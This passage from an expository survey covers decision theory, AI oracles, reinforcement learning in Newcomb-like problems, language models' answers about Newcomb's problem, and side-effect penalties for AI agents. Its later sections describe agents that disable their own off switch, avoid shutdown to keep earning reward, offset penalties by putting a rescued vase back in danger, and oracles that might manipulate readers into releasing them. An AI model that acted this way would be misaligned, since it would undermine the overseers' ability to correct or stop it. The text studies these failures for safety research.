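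He also offers a case in which FDT's followers seem to do worse. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he would probably never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore tells him to have children, and he has a much worse life than a causal theorist in his position. A defender could reply that families who followed the opposite advice would have died out, but her comparison would then include people who were never born. She could also call the case unfair because the man's existence depends on what his father did, but the million in Newcomb's problem also depends on what someone else did earlier.

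A problem that LessWrong contributors call *agent simulates predictor* tests the definition with rules that don't refer to any decision theory. The rules are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the predictor has little computing power and the agent has enough to simulate the predictor completely. By doing so, she learns the forecast and knows for certain what is in the opaque box. If she treats the contents as settled, she takes both boxes. The predictor can't simulate her, but it may be able to work out that agents like her reason this way, and if it does, it leaves the opaque box empty. A simpler agent who takes only the opaque box, without calculating anything, gets the million.

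If a fair problem is one where outcomes depend only on what agents do, this problem is unfair, even though the predictor's rule refers only to what it expects them to do. Suppose the predictor has a minute to think and leaves the box empty if it hasn't finished by then. Two agents both take one box, one by following a one-line rule and the other after an hour of calculation. The predictor finishes in time only for the first agent, so the first gets a million dollars and the second gets nothing, though they made the same choice.

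Any predictor with limited powers finds some agents easier to read than others. The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker is one such predictor, so excluding this problem would also exclude a favourite case of FDT's proponents. If we include it, a theory's success depends partly on how easily a weak predictor can follow its reasoning, and an agent does better if she doesn't act on the forecast she has calculated. She could resolve never to simulate weak predictors, but this would help only if the predictor could tell that she would keep the resolution. It is also unclear what FDT recommends, since its proponents have not explained whether the forecast still depends on her decision once she has worked it out. "Depends only on behaviour" doesn't yet define a class of problems, and each way of making the phrase precise favours some agents over others.

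### Several measures of success

Even if we agreed on a class of problems, we would still need to decide what to count. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill finds that Yudkowsky and Soares use several measures. They sometimes consider how much utility FDT's followers get over their lives, and sometimes how well they would do on average if they faced one dilemma repeatedly. Elsewhere they refer to expected utility without saying when to calculate it, to what theories tend to achieve in practice, or to results in fair problems. They also praise an agent for choosing what works best across possible worlds, even when she does badly in the actual one.

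MacAskill denies that lifetime utility, the measure Yudkowsky and Soares usually use, favours FDT in general. They say that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. MacAskill answers that this depends on the world she lives in and what her parent knows. If the predictors are long dead and the parent doesn't know what is in her boxes, he should hope she follows EDT or FDT. If he does know and she doesn't, he should hope she follows CDT, since she will then take the extra $1,000. If people burn followers of FDT at the stake, he should hope she follows anything else. In practice he wouldn't want her to calculate by any of these theories, because rules of thumb are much quicker.

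Schwarz agrees that an engineer might reasonably ask which agent would do best over its lifetime. But the engineer could also change what the agent cares about. A causal theorist who cares about her twin's prison sentence as much as her own will cooperate with the twin, and one who is too proud to give in to blackmail will rarely receive threats. In the comments under his review, Schwarz suggests testing theories across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how people came to face them. He expects selfish followers of CDT to beat selfish followers of FDT on this test, though he admits he can't prove that the test is a better one.

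Demski's reply to MacAskill gives a single measure, the expected value of a policy under the prior for the problem. Updateless decision theory does best by that measure, at least when a single agent faces a well-defined sequence of chances and choices. Demski explains that the FDT paper didn't focus on this measure because it becomes unclear when agents are uncertain about logic and mathematics, which were the cases the paper was meant to address. MacAskill found it striking that the paper never mentions the measure. The measure is much clearer than "utility achieved", but an updateless agent maximises exactly this quantity, so her success by it can't persuade someone who thinks she should use what she has learned. Schwarz's complaint about the argument for EDT applies here too.

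### The exchange of 2026

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog renewed the attack on FDT in 2026, and *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* replied on LessWrong. In one disputed case, "Newcomb's Revenge", a being called Omicron gives $1,000,000 to anyone who would take the extra $1,000 in Newcomb's problem. Causal theorists collect the million and followers of FDT apparently don't. Yudkowsky and Soares had described almost the same case in 2017 and conceded it. MacAskill and Schwarz had already objected that each theory does best by its own standard.

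The reply adds two points. The first is that FDT fails in Newcomb's Revenge only if Omicron deceives the simulated agent. If she knows that her answer may be part of Omicron's test, under FDT she should take both boxes, and the real agent gets $1,001,000. If she wrongly believes she is in an ordinary Newcomb problem, under FDT she should take one box, and the real agent gets only $1,000.

The second point is that problems with deception come in mirror-image pairs. In "Newcomb's Apology", the million goes to people who would take one box in Newcomb's problem, so followers of FDT get $1,001,000 and followers of CDT get $1,000. If we give this problem and its mirror image equal weight, both theories total $1,002,000. Problems that directly reward people for holding a theory cancel out in the same way. That leaves the ordinary Newcomb problem, where, by the reply's scoring, FDT gets $1,000,000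 and CDT gets $1,000.

CDT would gain no ground on FDT in a mirror image of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor openly rewards people for taking both boxes, because FDT would also recommend taking both. This is an advantage for FDT, and one commenter makes much the same point. The equal weights are harder to defend, because agents may not meet both problems in a pair equally often. Another commenter considers Newcomb's problem itself unfair because it penalises people for choosing whatever is causally most useful.

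A further comment suggests that CDT and FDT may score the same. To rule out deception, the reply requires the simulated and real agents to have the same information, so neither can tell which she is. This gives even a causal theorist who cares about the real person's winnings a reason to take one box, just as a lifelike simulation gives her a reason to pay in counterfactual mugging. If she is simulated, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million, and if she is real, it costs her $1,000. At even odds she gains 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 on average, so she takes one box, and CDT earns the same million as FDT.

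## What does an AI agent hold fixed when it compares its options?

Most agents in these thought experiments have been people, who can seldom prove in advance what they will do. A program that can read its own source code can sometimes do so, which makes even a trivial choice hard to model.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare two agents. Alexei is playing a video game, which he can treat as a function that turns button presses into results. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change. Her action is a fact about that world, and since she will take only one action, it is not clear what she is comparing when she compares her options.

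### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant write the agent and its world as two short programs, where the world pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10.

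This looks safe, because the 10 is obviously worth more. Yet if the search goes on long enough, the agent always takes the $5.

The trouble comes from the word "if". In the agent's logic, an if-statement counts as true whenever its first part is false, so "if I take the 10, I get nothing" is true of any agent that takes the 5. Let P be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". The argument then runs as follows:

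1. Suppose a proof of P exists. The agent will find it and take the 5, because 5 is more than 0.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take the 10, so the second half is true as well.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can establish this much by reading the two programs.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, states that a system able to prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.
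5. So the agent proves P and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. More thinking time doesn't help, because it lets the agent find the proof. Experience doesn't help either, because the agent never takes the 10 and so never observes the result. They admit to cheating slightly by writing a program that takes the 5 when it finds a proof and the 10 by default. If the program instead acts on the first proof it finds about either bill, its choice depends on its search order.

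An agent that uses probabilities has a related problem. To find the value of taking the 10, an evidential theorist divides by the probability that she takes it. If she is certain she won't, she has to divide zero by zero.

This agent treats its own choice as settled while it asks what a different choice would bring, much as the student who didn't study treated his exam result as settled while he varied his studying. P is true, but the agent can't use it to choose, because choosing requires a counterfactual and P isn't one. The right counterfactual is easy to find from outside. We look at the world program alone, as Alexei looks at his game, treat the agent's output as something we can set, and see that choosing 10 yields 10. But if the world contains a second copy of the agent, we have to decide whether setting one output also sets the other, and the disputes about logical counterfactuals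 return. Demski and Garrabrant say that whether Emmy controls one robot or two depends on where she draws the boundary around herself.

### The next act or the whole policy

One way to avoid dividing by zero is to forbid the agent from being sure of its own acts. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) do this in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, where the agent follows a fixed policy but its model of the world must give every available act a nonzero probability. They accept that this makes the model wrong about the agent, and study how such an agent plans over many steps.

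They find that EDT splits in two. At each step, the agent has to predict what it will observe next, and it can count different things as evidence:

- Action-evidential: P(next observation | history, next act)
- Policy-evidential: P(next observation | history, all the acts its policy prescribes from now on)
- Causal: P(next observation | history, do(next act))

CDT doesn't split into separate versions. Everitt and colleagues prove that adding future interventions to the third formula changes nothing, because an intervention provides no evidence about hidden facts.

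A variant of the smoking lesion illustrates the split. Half of all agents carry a parasite that makes them fond of cats and will lower their utility by 10. An agent first decides whether to see a doctor, which lowers his utility by 4 and removes any parasite. If he stays away, he may meet a kitten, and petting it adds 1. Healthy agents always meet a kitten and pet it 20% of the time. Infected agents meet one only 20% of the time, but when they do, they pet it 80% of the time. An evidential agent of either kind would leave the kitten alone, for the same reason that an evidential theorist avoids smoking.

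Staying away from the doctor is no evidence about the parasite. So the action-evidential agent gives himself a 40% chance of falling sick without meeting a kitten. He has a 60% chance of meeting one, and once he has declined to pet it, his chance of being infected will be only 1 in 21. He values staying away at

0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (1/21) × (−10) ≈ −4.3

The doctor costs 4, so he goes. The policy-evidential agent also counts the fact that his policy is not to pet kittens, which is more typical of healthy agents. He values staying away at about −3.5 and saves the fee. (A causal agent sees the doctor, and would pet the kitten if she met one.)

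But the figure of −3.5 depends on a move that affects nothing. To condition on a policy, Everitt and colleagues keep only the histories in which every act matches it. In their model, an agent who falls sick without meeting a kitten still has to answer "yes" or "no", each with probability ½. Conditioning therefore drops half of these histories, although the answer has nothing to do with the parasite. If we delete the move, staying away from the doctor is worth about −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent goes too. If we instead condition on his disposition to leave a kitten alone if he met one, his chance of infection is 20%, staying away is worth −2, and he doesn't go. So we can't condition on a policy until we specify what counts as evidence of having it.

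The modeller also has to decide which uncertainties to represent as hidden facts and which as chance. In the usual model of Newcomb's problem, the contents of the box are a hidden fact. We could write another model with no hidden facts, in which the agent gets a million 99% of the time if she one-boxes and 1% of the time if she two-boxes. Every probability of an act or a payoff stays the same, and so do the choices of both evidential agents. But the causal agent switches to one-boxing, because nothing in the new model is settled before she acts. She could object that the new model misdescribes the case, since the predictor filled the box before she chose. An AI system that learned its model only from records of acts and payoffs would find both models equally accurate. Everitt and colleagues leave open how to choose between them.

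Both evidential agents also refuse a free look into the opaque box. They know they would take both boxes once they saw the contents, so they expect far less money if they look than the $990,000 they expect if they don't. A causal agent takes both boxes either way and doesn't care whether she looks.

### A forecast that nobody reads

In AI safety, an *oracle* is a system that only answers questions. Its answers are still acts that can change what it is trying to predict. Suppose a company will make a profit of 6 if no forecast appears. If an oracle publishes a forecast, investors and customers react, and the profit becomes 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. A forecast of 6 then leads to a profit of 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The only forecast that comes true is 10.5, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. An oracle that we reward for accuracy after publication would learn to answer 10.5.

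Most people who ask about the company probably want to hear 6. Armstrong and O'Rourke, who invented this example in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), worry about manipulation as well as accuracy. If a very capable oracle is rewarded through what its readers do, it has a reason to write whatever will manipulate them, perhaps into releasing it.

Their *counterfactual oracle* earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. After it answers, a chance device occasionally triggers an "erasure". The answer then goes to an automatic scorer, which waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for being close. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets nothing and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. In symbols, the reward is

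R = I<sub>E</sub> × S(F, o)

F is the quantity the oracle is asked about, such as the company's profit, and o is the oracle's answer. I<sub>E</sub> is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if not. S is a *proper scoring rule*, which means the oracle's best answer under it is its honest expectation. One such rule is minus the squared error, −(F − o)². The oracle is rewarded only when there is an erasure, so it does best by answering E[F | E], the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. In the company example, this value is 6.

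Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way on 26 fictional companies, whose profits without a forecast ran from 25 down to 0. Its error fell to zero when nobody saw the forecast but persisted when the forecast was public, because the network was not trained to predict profits after people had read the forecast.

The design holds fixed that nobody reads the answer, even though somebody usually does. The oracle still decides by conditioning, but it conditions on an erasure that happens by chance, so the result is the same as if the erasure were forced. The oracle doesn't need an account of how the world would differ without its answer, because the answer is sometimes actually erased.

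This only works if people behave after an erasure as they would if no oracle existed. Suppose they respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle can foresee this, so its best answer is a forecast of what happens after people read the second oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore rule out asking again. Some questions are also hard to score. An oracle can say something useful about whether a medical treatment works only if somebody tries the treatment after an erasure. The scorer must also be safe from manipulation.

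*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an oracle whose answers are erased only in the imagined world it uses for planning. People still receive every real answer, but the forecast is only as good as the oracle's model of a world where nobody reads its answers, and no real erasures test that model. The paper also points out that people who ask about future dangers hope the answer will be self-negating. They want to hear what will happen if nobody is warned, so that they can prevent it.

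### What trial and error teaches

The designers of these agents chose what to hold fixed. Many AI systems instead learn by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries different actions and does more of what earns rewards. Nobody has to choose a decision theory for such a program, but training may lead it to act in line with one.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied learners whose rewards depend on their policy as well as their act in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). Their everyday example is a self-driving car. On any single day, driving carefully prevents accidents and adds little time. But once other drivers know that cars of this type are always careful, they cut in front, and careful driving becomes slower and less safe than a one-day trial would suggest.

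In this version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p that the learner takes one box, and fills the opaque box with probability p. The opaque box is worth 10 if full, and the small box is worth 5.

| | Average reward | If p = 0.9 | If p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 10p | 9 | 0 |
| Take both | 10p + 5 | 14 | 5 |

The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10 each time. But the learner estimates what each *act* earns, and whatever p is, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. So it takes both more often, p falls, and it ends up earning 5 each time.

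Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, its estimates become accurate, and it eventually takes only the acts that look best, then the policy must be *ratifiable*. A policy is ratifiable if every act the learner takes under it is among the best available, given that the predictor expects that policy. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable. The learner has no concept of causation, but it sometimes tries acts at random. The predictor can't foresee these tries, so comparing their results shows the effect of the act with the forecast held fixed.

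The result depends heavily on what the predictor predicts. Bell and colleagues mention in a footnote that in most versions of the problem, the predictor predicts the act itself with some fixed accuracy, and the agent can't evade prediction by randomising. In those versions, the forecast changes with the act the learner tries, so one-boxing would earn far more on average, and the same algorithm would learn to take one box.

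The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a learner settles on a policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death goes to whichever of two cities he expects a man to be in. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always does what currently looks best can't follow that policy, so it keeps changing which city it favors. In a variant where dying in Aleppo is less bad than dying in Damascus, learners that reduced their randomness slowly enough did reach the best policy, which was to choose Aleppo two-thirds of the time. In rock-paper-scissors with heavy penalties for losing, the learners seemed to cycle forever, though Bell and colleagues couldn't prove it.

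Their theorems cover only learners that estimate the value of each act from experience, and leave open what happens to learners that adjust their policies directly or build a model of the world. A learner that stops experimenting may get stuck on one box, because it never discovers that taking both pays more. Earlier researchers had studied learners that assign values to whole policies, which tend to reach the policy with the highest evidential value. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) generalised the setting to environments that keep a copy of the agent and train it separately, to find out what the agent would do in situations it never meets. It describes one-boxing as clearly optimal in such a set-up. That is true if we score policies, but a learner that scores acts will still not discover it.

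An agent's behaviour also depends on who gives the rewards. *Approval-directed agency* (Oesterheld, 2019) considers an agent that tries to earn a high score from an overseer, who calculates each act's expected value. The agent and the overseer each have a decision theory, and which one describes the agent's behaviour depends on the situation. For example, if the overseer scored acts in Newcomb's problem by their evidential value before anyone opened the box, even an agent that follows causal decision theory would get the best score by taking one box.

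### What language models answer

Language models are trained on a lot of writing about Newcomb's problem, so researchers can ask them about it. In December 2024, Oesterheld and several colleagues published a dataset of Newcomb-like questions. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports their finding that models whose answers leaned more toward taking one box also did better on decision-theory questions with right answers and on general tests of ability.

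The dataset, now called DTBench, has 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions, according to the research group Epoch AI. Of these, 407 test capability, such as whether a model can work out what a theory recommends, and random guessing would get 40% of them right. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether to take one box, and have no official answer. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) explains that each attitude answer carries a tag showing whether it agrees with EDT, CDT, both or neither. One of the capability questions that *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) prints is whether Alice, who is about to play the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, should buy and wear a sleep mask. (An evidential theorist might well want one, for the same reason that Everitt's agents refuse to look.)

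Current models answer nearly all the capability questions correctly. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 gets 98% of them right. Other models have understood EDT much better than CDT. *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, a University of Latvia thesis on how language models handle Newcomb-like problems, collected 5,760 responses from 15 models on 64 problems. On average, 84% of the responses supported EDT. But the models were right about EDT 93.8% of the time and about CDT only 48.7%, so some of them may have favoured EDT because they couldn't work out what the alternative was.

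Informal tests of leading models gave similar results. In June 2025, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* found that the major models all endorsed taking one box in Newcomb's problem. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* repeated the test in early 2026 with seven newer models, which all took one box. When the second test replaced the million dollars with $1,001, two models, DeepSeek and Kimi, switched to taking both boxes.

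A model can make this switch without being inconsistent. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, one box is now worth about $991 and both are worth about $1,010, so EDT and FDT both recommend two-boxing. With a perfect predictor, one box pays $1,001 and both pay $1,000. DeepSeek assumed 99% accuracy and switched, while Claude compared $1,001 with $1,000 and did not. They disagreed at least partly because the predictor's accuracy was missing and they filled it in differently. Grok is harder to explain, because it calculated roughly the same values as DeepSeek and still took one box. The post calls this more principled, but it is hard to say what the principle would be, since none of the three main theories recommends one-boxing on those figures.

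The models that answered the smoking lesion problem all chose to smoke. Smoking and one-boxing together fit FDT better than ordinary EDT. The post acknowledges that these choices may only reflect what people write about these problems online.

Changing the prize changes the problem, but two papers from October 2026 changed only the wording, though neither used a problem with a predictor. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) gave seven models a game with a poor default option. With the original wording, two models fixated on the default and four rejected it. After a trivial rewording, three of those four fixated on it instead. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) described the same probabilities as gains or as losses, and the advice of all seven models it tested shifted. On average, conversational paraphrases shifted the advice as much as the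 paper's fixed templates did.

Psychologists call it a framing effect when a change in wording changes people's answers even though the facts stay the same, which distinguishes it from a framing choice. If a model took one box under one wording of Newcomb's problem and two under another, we would need to check that both wordings described the same problem before concluding that its decision theory was unstable.

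### When a model plays against its copies

A model may endorse one theory and act on another. The June 2025 test came with the caveat that a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. Pilot results also suggested that models are less likely to cooperate in the twin prisoner's dilemma than to take one box in Newcomb's problem, although the two problems have much the same structure.

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes a 2026 experiment that relates a model's choices to its statements. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 32 versions of the twin prisoner's dilemma. Each prompt described the other player as a copy of Kimi reading the same text. If both cooperate, each earns 1 point, and if both defect, each earns nothing. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 points and the cooperator loses 1.

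For each prompt, Kimi produced 16 responses. Each response's grade was its average score against the other 15, and training reinforced the response according to how far that grade was above or below the group's average. Suppose 12 responses cooperate and four defect. Each cooperator is scored against 11 cooperators and four defectors, and averages (11 − 4)/15 ≈ 0.47. Each defector is scored against 12 cooperators and three defectors, and averages 24/15 = 1.6. The group's average is 0.75, so training encourages defection, as it would in any mixed group. The method holds the other 15 responses fixed when grading each one, as a causal theorist would.

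The training incentives don't quite match the game the prompt describes. Each response earns 1 point if all 16 cooperate and nothing if all defect. But in both cases every response matches the group's average, so training reinforces none of them, and Kimi gains nothing from cooperating as a group. One reader who generally prefers FDT commented that FDT should probably recommend defection in this setting too.

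After 70 steps of training, Kimi was also 3.4 times as likely as before to say that CDT is the correct decision theory, measured over 1,000 samples. For comparison, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT in all 100 samples. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 of Kimi's answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two changed the other way. The experiment was designed to make the effect easy to observe. According to the paper, it is very unlikely that companies train their models on games that mirror this one so directly, and later training might easily override the change.

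Kimi's answers after training also depended on how the question was framed. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, Kimi answered "yes" in none of 20 tries before training and in 18 of 20 after. But when asked whether LessWrong, many of whose users favour cooperating, recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, the trained model still answered "yes" in none of 20 tries. Its written reasoning seemed to lead it to agree that cooperation is rational.

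## What is an AI's impact measured against?

A designer who rewards an AI agent for finishing a task can't list everything it should leave alone. Suppose a robot gets more reward the faster it carries a box across a room, and a vase stands on the shortest route. The robot loses nothing by knocking the vase over unless the designer thought to penalize that, and she would need more penalties for spilled paint, deleted files and everything else she failed to foresee. Researchers have therefore looked for one general penalty on *side effects*, changes to the world that the task doesn't require.

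Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract such a penalty from the reward. In slightly simplified symbols, the agent receives at each step

R − λ × d(s, b)

R is the reward for the task, s is the present state of the world, and b is a *baseline*, the state against which the designer measures the agent's effects. The function d gives the distance between s and b, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable λ, the penalty for breaking a vase outweighs the few seconds saved, but the penalty for breaking eggs doesn't outweigh the reward for making an omelette.

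The wish to avoid side effects doesn't settle which baseline to use, so the baseline is a framing choice. Designers have mostly considered three.

| Baseline | What is varied | What is held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Every change since the start, whoever caused it | The world as it was when the agent began |
| Inaction from the start | All the agent's acts so far | The starting state, and how people and nature behave |
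| Inaction at this step ("stepwise") | Only the agent's latest act | Everything before that act, including the agent's earlier acts |

### Sushi and a vase

In one of Krakovna and colleagues' small grid worlds, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a customer, who eats it when it arrives. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as fast whether or not it takes the sushi off the belt. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent takes the sushi. The sushi was uneaten at the start, and nobody can restore that state once the customer has eaten it, so the agent reduces its penalty by stopping her from eating. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*. With either inaction baseline, the agent leaves the sushi alone, because the customer would also have eaten it if the agent had done nothing.

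Another belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. If the agent had done nothing from the start, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a departure from that baseline. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for each step on which the vase is intact but would have been broken. If it rescues the vase and leaves it safe for 15 such steps, it ends with 35 points. If it collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, so that the vase breaks after three such steps, it ends with 47. Undoing the rescue to avoid the penalty is called *offsetting*. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to do this, because a safe vase becomes part of the baseline once the agent has lifted it, and the agent is penalized only for the lift.

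| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the dish | Leaves the vase safe |
| Inaction from the start | Leaves the dish | Puts the vase back |
| Inaction at this step | Leaves the dish | Leaves the vase safe |

The table gives the typical result for each baseline, but the result also depends on the distance measure. Krakovna and colleagues favour *relative reachability*. For every possible state of the world, the agent compares how easily it could get there from the present state and from the baseline, then averages the losses. A cruder measure depends only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline. An agent using that measure left the sushi alone even with the starting state as its baseline, but only because it couldn't get back to the starting state whatever it did, so its penalty was already at the maximum. For the same reason, its penalty would be no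 greater for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one.

When the baseline was inaction from the start, five of the eight versions of the penalty led the agent to put the vase back, and a sixth did so some of the time. The other two penalized only changes that the agent couldn't reverse. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so the agent had no penalty to avoid by putting it back.

### Keeping other goals attainable

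The stepwise baseline comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, and Krakovna and colleagues adopted a variant of it when they revised their paper. Turner and colleagues combined it with a new measure of distance, and called the result *attainable utility preservation* (AUP). They reasoned that a designer who gets the reward wrong will want to correct it later, so the agent should stay about as able to pursue other goals as it was before. It receives

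R<sub>AUP</sub>(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Penalty(s, a) = Σ<sub>i</sub> |Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) − Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σ<sub>i</sub> Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅)

Here a is the act, ∅ is doing nothing, and i runs over a list of auxiliary goals. Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) is the reward the agent could expect for goal i if it did a and then pursued goal i as well as it could. Dividing by Scale makes the size of the penalty independent of the units the designer uses to score the goals.

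The auxiliary goals need not include the designer's intended goal. Turner and colleagues usually generated 30 goals at random, and found that five were enough to stop an agent from pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner. An action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many others, so random goals can stand in for the intended one.

The method was tested in five grid worlds. Depending on the world, the agent could wedge a crate, bump into a person, disable its own off switch, rescue a vase and then put it back, or block a pallet on its way to someone. The agents with a penalty planned nine steps ahead.

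| Version | Where it failed |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Crate, person, off switch |
| AUP, starting state | Off switch, pallet |
| AUP, inaction from the start | Vase |
| AUP, inaction at this step | Nowhere |
| AUP, inaction at this step, penalising losses only | Off switch |

The failures with the pallet and the vase match the 2018 sushi and vase results, although the distance measure is different. The last row shows why AUP penalises gains as well as losses. An agent that escapes shutdown becomes better able to pursue almost every goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. These worlds are tiny and each tests for a known fault, so a perfect score in them is weak evidence about larger worlds.

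Too high a weight λ can also make the agent useless. Reaching the goal square ends the episode, so the agent can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. The penalty then equals the scale, and finishing a task worth 1 point gives the agent a net reward of 1 − λ. At Turner and colleagues' usual weight of 0.67, the agent still gains 0.33 by finishing, but at any weight above 1 it never finishes.

### Late effects and open doors

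Comparing an act with doing nothing for only one step can miss nearly all of the act's effect. A simpler AUP agent, which did not plan ahead, disabled its off switch. Suppose its only auxiliary goal is to stay on, which earns 1 point a step, and each step's reward counts 0.4% less than the last. The agent can expect 250 points if it disables the switch now, and 249 if it does nothing now, because it can still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore 1 point, even though an agent that never touched the switch would soon be off permanently.

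Turner and colleagues fix this by having the agent also imagine doing nothing for several steps after its action. The agent compares "disable the switch, then do nothing" with "do nothing throughout", and now finds a large difference. Krakovna and colleagues call these imagined futures *inaction rollouts*. They are also needed when the agent drops a vase from a high building, because the vase is still intact just after the agent lets go, and by the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing.

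However, rollouts don't give the agent a reason to prevent delayed harm from its earlier actions. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over and break a vase. The rollout predicts this, so the agent is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. At the next step the door is already open, and the vase will break if the agent does nothing. Going to the shop therefore adds no further penalty, while closing the door takes time and doesn't cancel the earlier one. If the penalty covers changes of every kind, as in AUP, the agent would even be penalized for closing the door, because that would save a vase that would otherwise break.

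If the baseline is inaction from the start, the agent closes the door, because the vase would have been safe if the agent had stayed at home. But the same baseline also leads an agent to put a rescued vase back on the belt. Both agents are undoing an effect of their own actions. Putting the vase back is bad because saving it was the purpose of the rescue, while closing the door is good because the draught was only a side effect of going shopping. None of the three baselines represents that difference. Flo, summarising the problem for the Alignment Newsletter, described a tradeoff between penalising delayed effects and avoiding offsetting.

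Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2020 that designers measure impact against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start, and use the task reward to discourage offsetting, such as putting a rescued vase back in danger. If the agent earns a point at every step on which the vase is safe, rather than once for lifting it, it has no reason to put the vase back. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raised three difficulties. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also outweigh real harms. Many tasks have no clear point of completion. An agent that keeps earning reward after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched off.

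### Rewarding an agent for what it could do next

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues also replaced the penalty with a bonus. The agent earns a larger bonus the faster it could complete a hypothetical next task, starting from the state in which it has left the world. That task is drawn at random from all the states the agent might have to bring about. A broken vase lowers the bonus because some of the possible tasks need a vase.

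This bonus alone leads to interference, since some possible tasks also need the sushi. The paper therefore adds an imaginary second agent, which did nothing during the present task and then attempts the same new one. The real agent gets credit only when both have finished, so for each possible task it earns

γ<sup>max(N, N′)</sup>

N and N′ are the numbers of steps that the real agent and the idle agent would need to complete a task, and γ is slightly less than 1. If the customer eats the sushi by default, the idle agent can never complete a task that needs it, so N′ is infinite and the credit is zero, whether or not the real agent has grabbed the dish. If the real agent has broken a vase that would otherwise have survived, N is infinite for a task that needs the vase, and the agent loses credit it could have had.

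An exact version of the method avoided both interference and side effects in every grid world where Krakovna and colleagues could run it. It ran out of memory on the largest, so they also trained a neural network to approximate the bonus. With the network, adding the idle agent as a baseline cut interference with other people's activities from 0.64 incidents per episode to 0.05, but did not change the number of side effects in any world. In the largest world, the agent caused 1.04 side effects per episode with or without the baseline, compared with 3 for an agent with no bonus.

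Krakovna and colleagues prove that the method prevents interference only where nothing happens by chance. Suppose a visitor walks in on 10% of days and knocks over the vase. They want the agent to leave her alone on those days and to keep the vase safe on the others. The baseline should therefore hold fixed whether she was going to come today. A programmer can do this in a simulation by replaying the same random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do it outside one.

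Lindner and colleagues suggest the opposite, comparing probabilities averaged over everything the agent doesn't control. They worry about chaos, because almost any movement eventually changes the weather, so an agent that compared one exact future with another would find that everything it did had an enormous impact. Averaging removes that problem but brings back the one with the visitor. An agent that always stopped her, and broke the vase itself on a random 10% of days, would match the average perfectly if only the vase were counted.

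### When doing nothing is dangerous

In many jobs it isn't safe to stop. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that such an agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Comparing against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start doesn't help if it took over the wheel from a human at full speed, because the car would have crashed in that case too.

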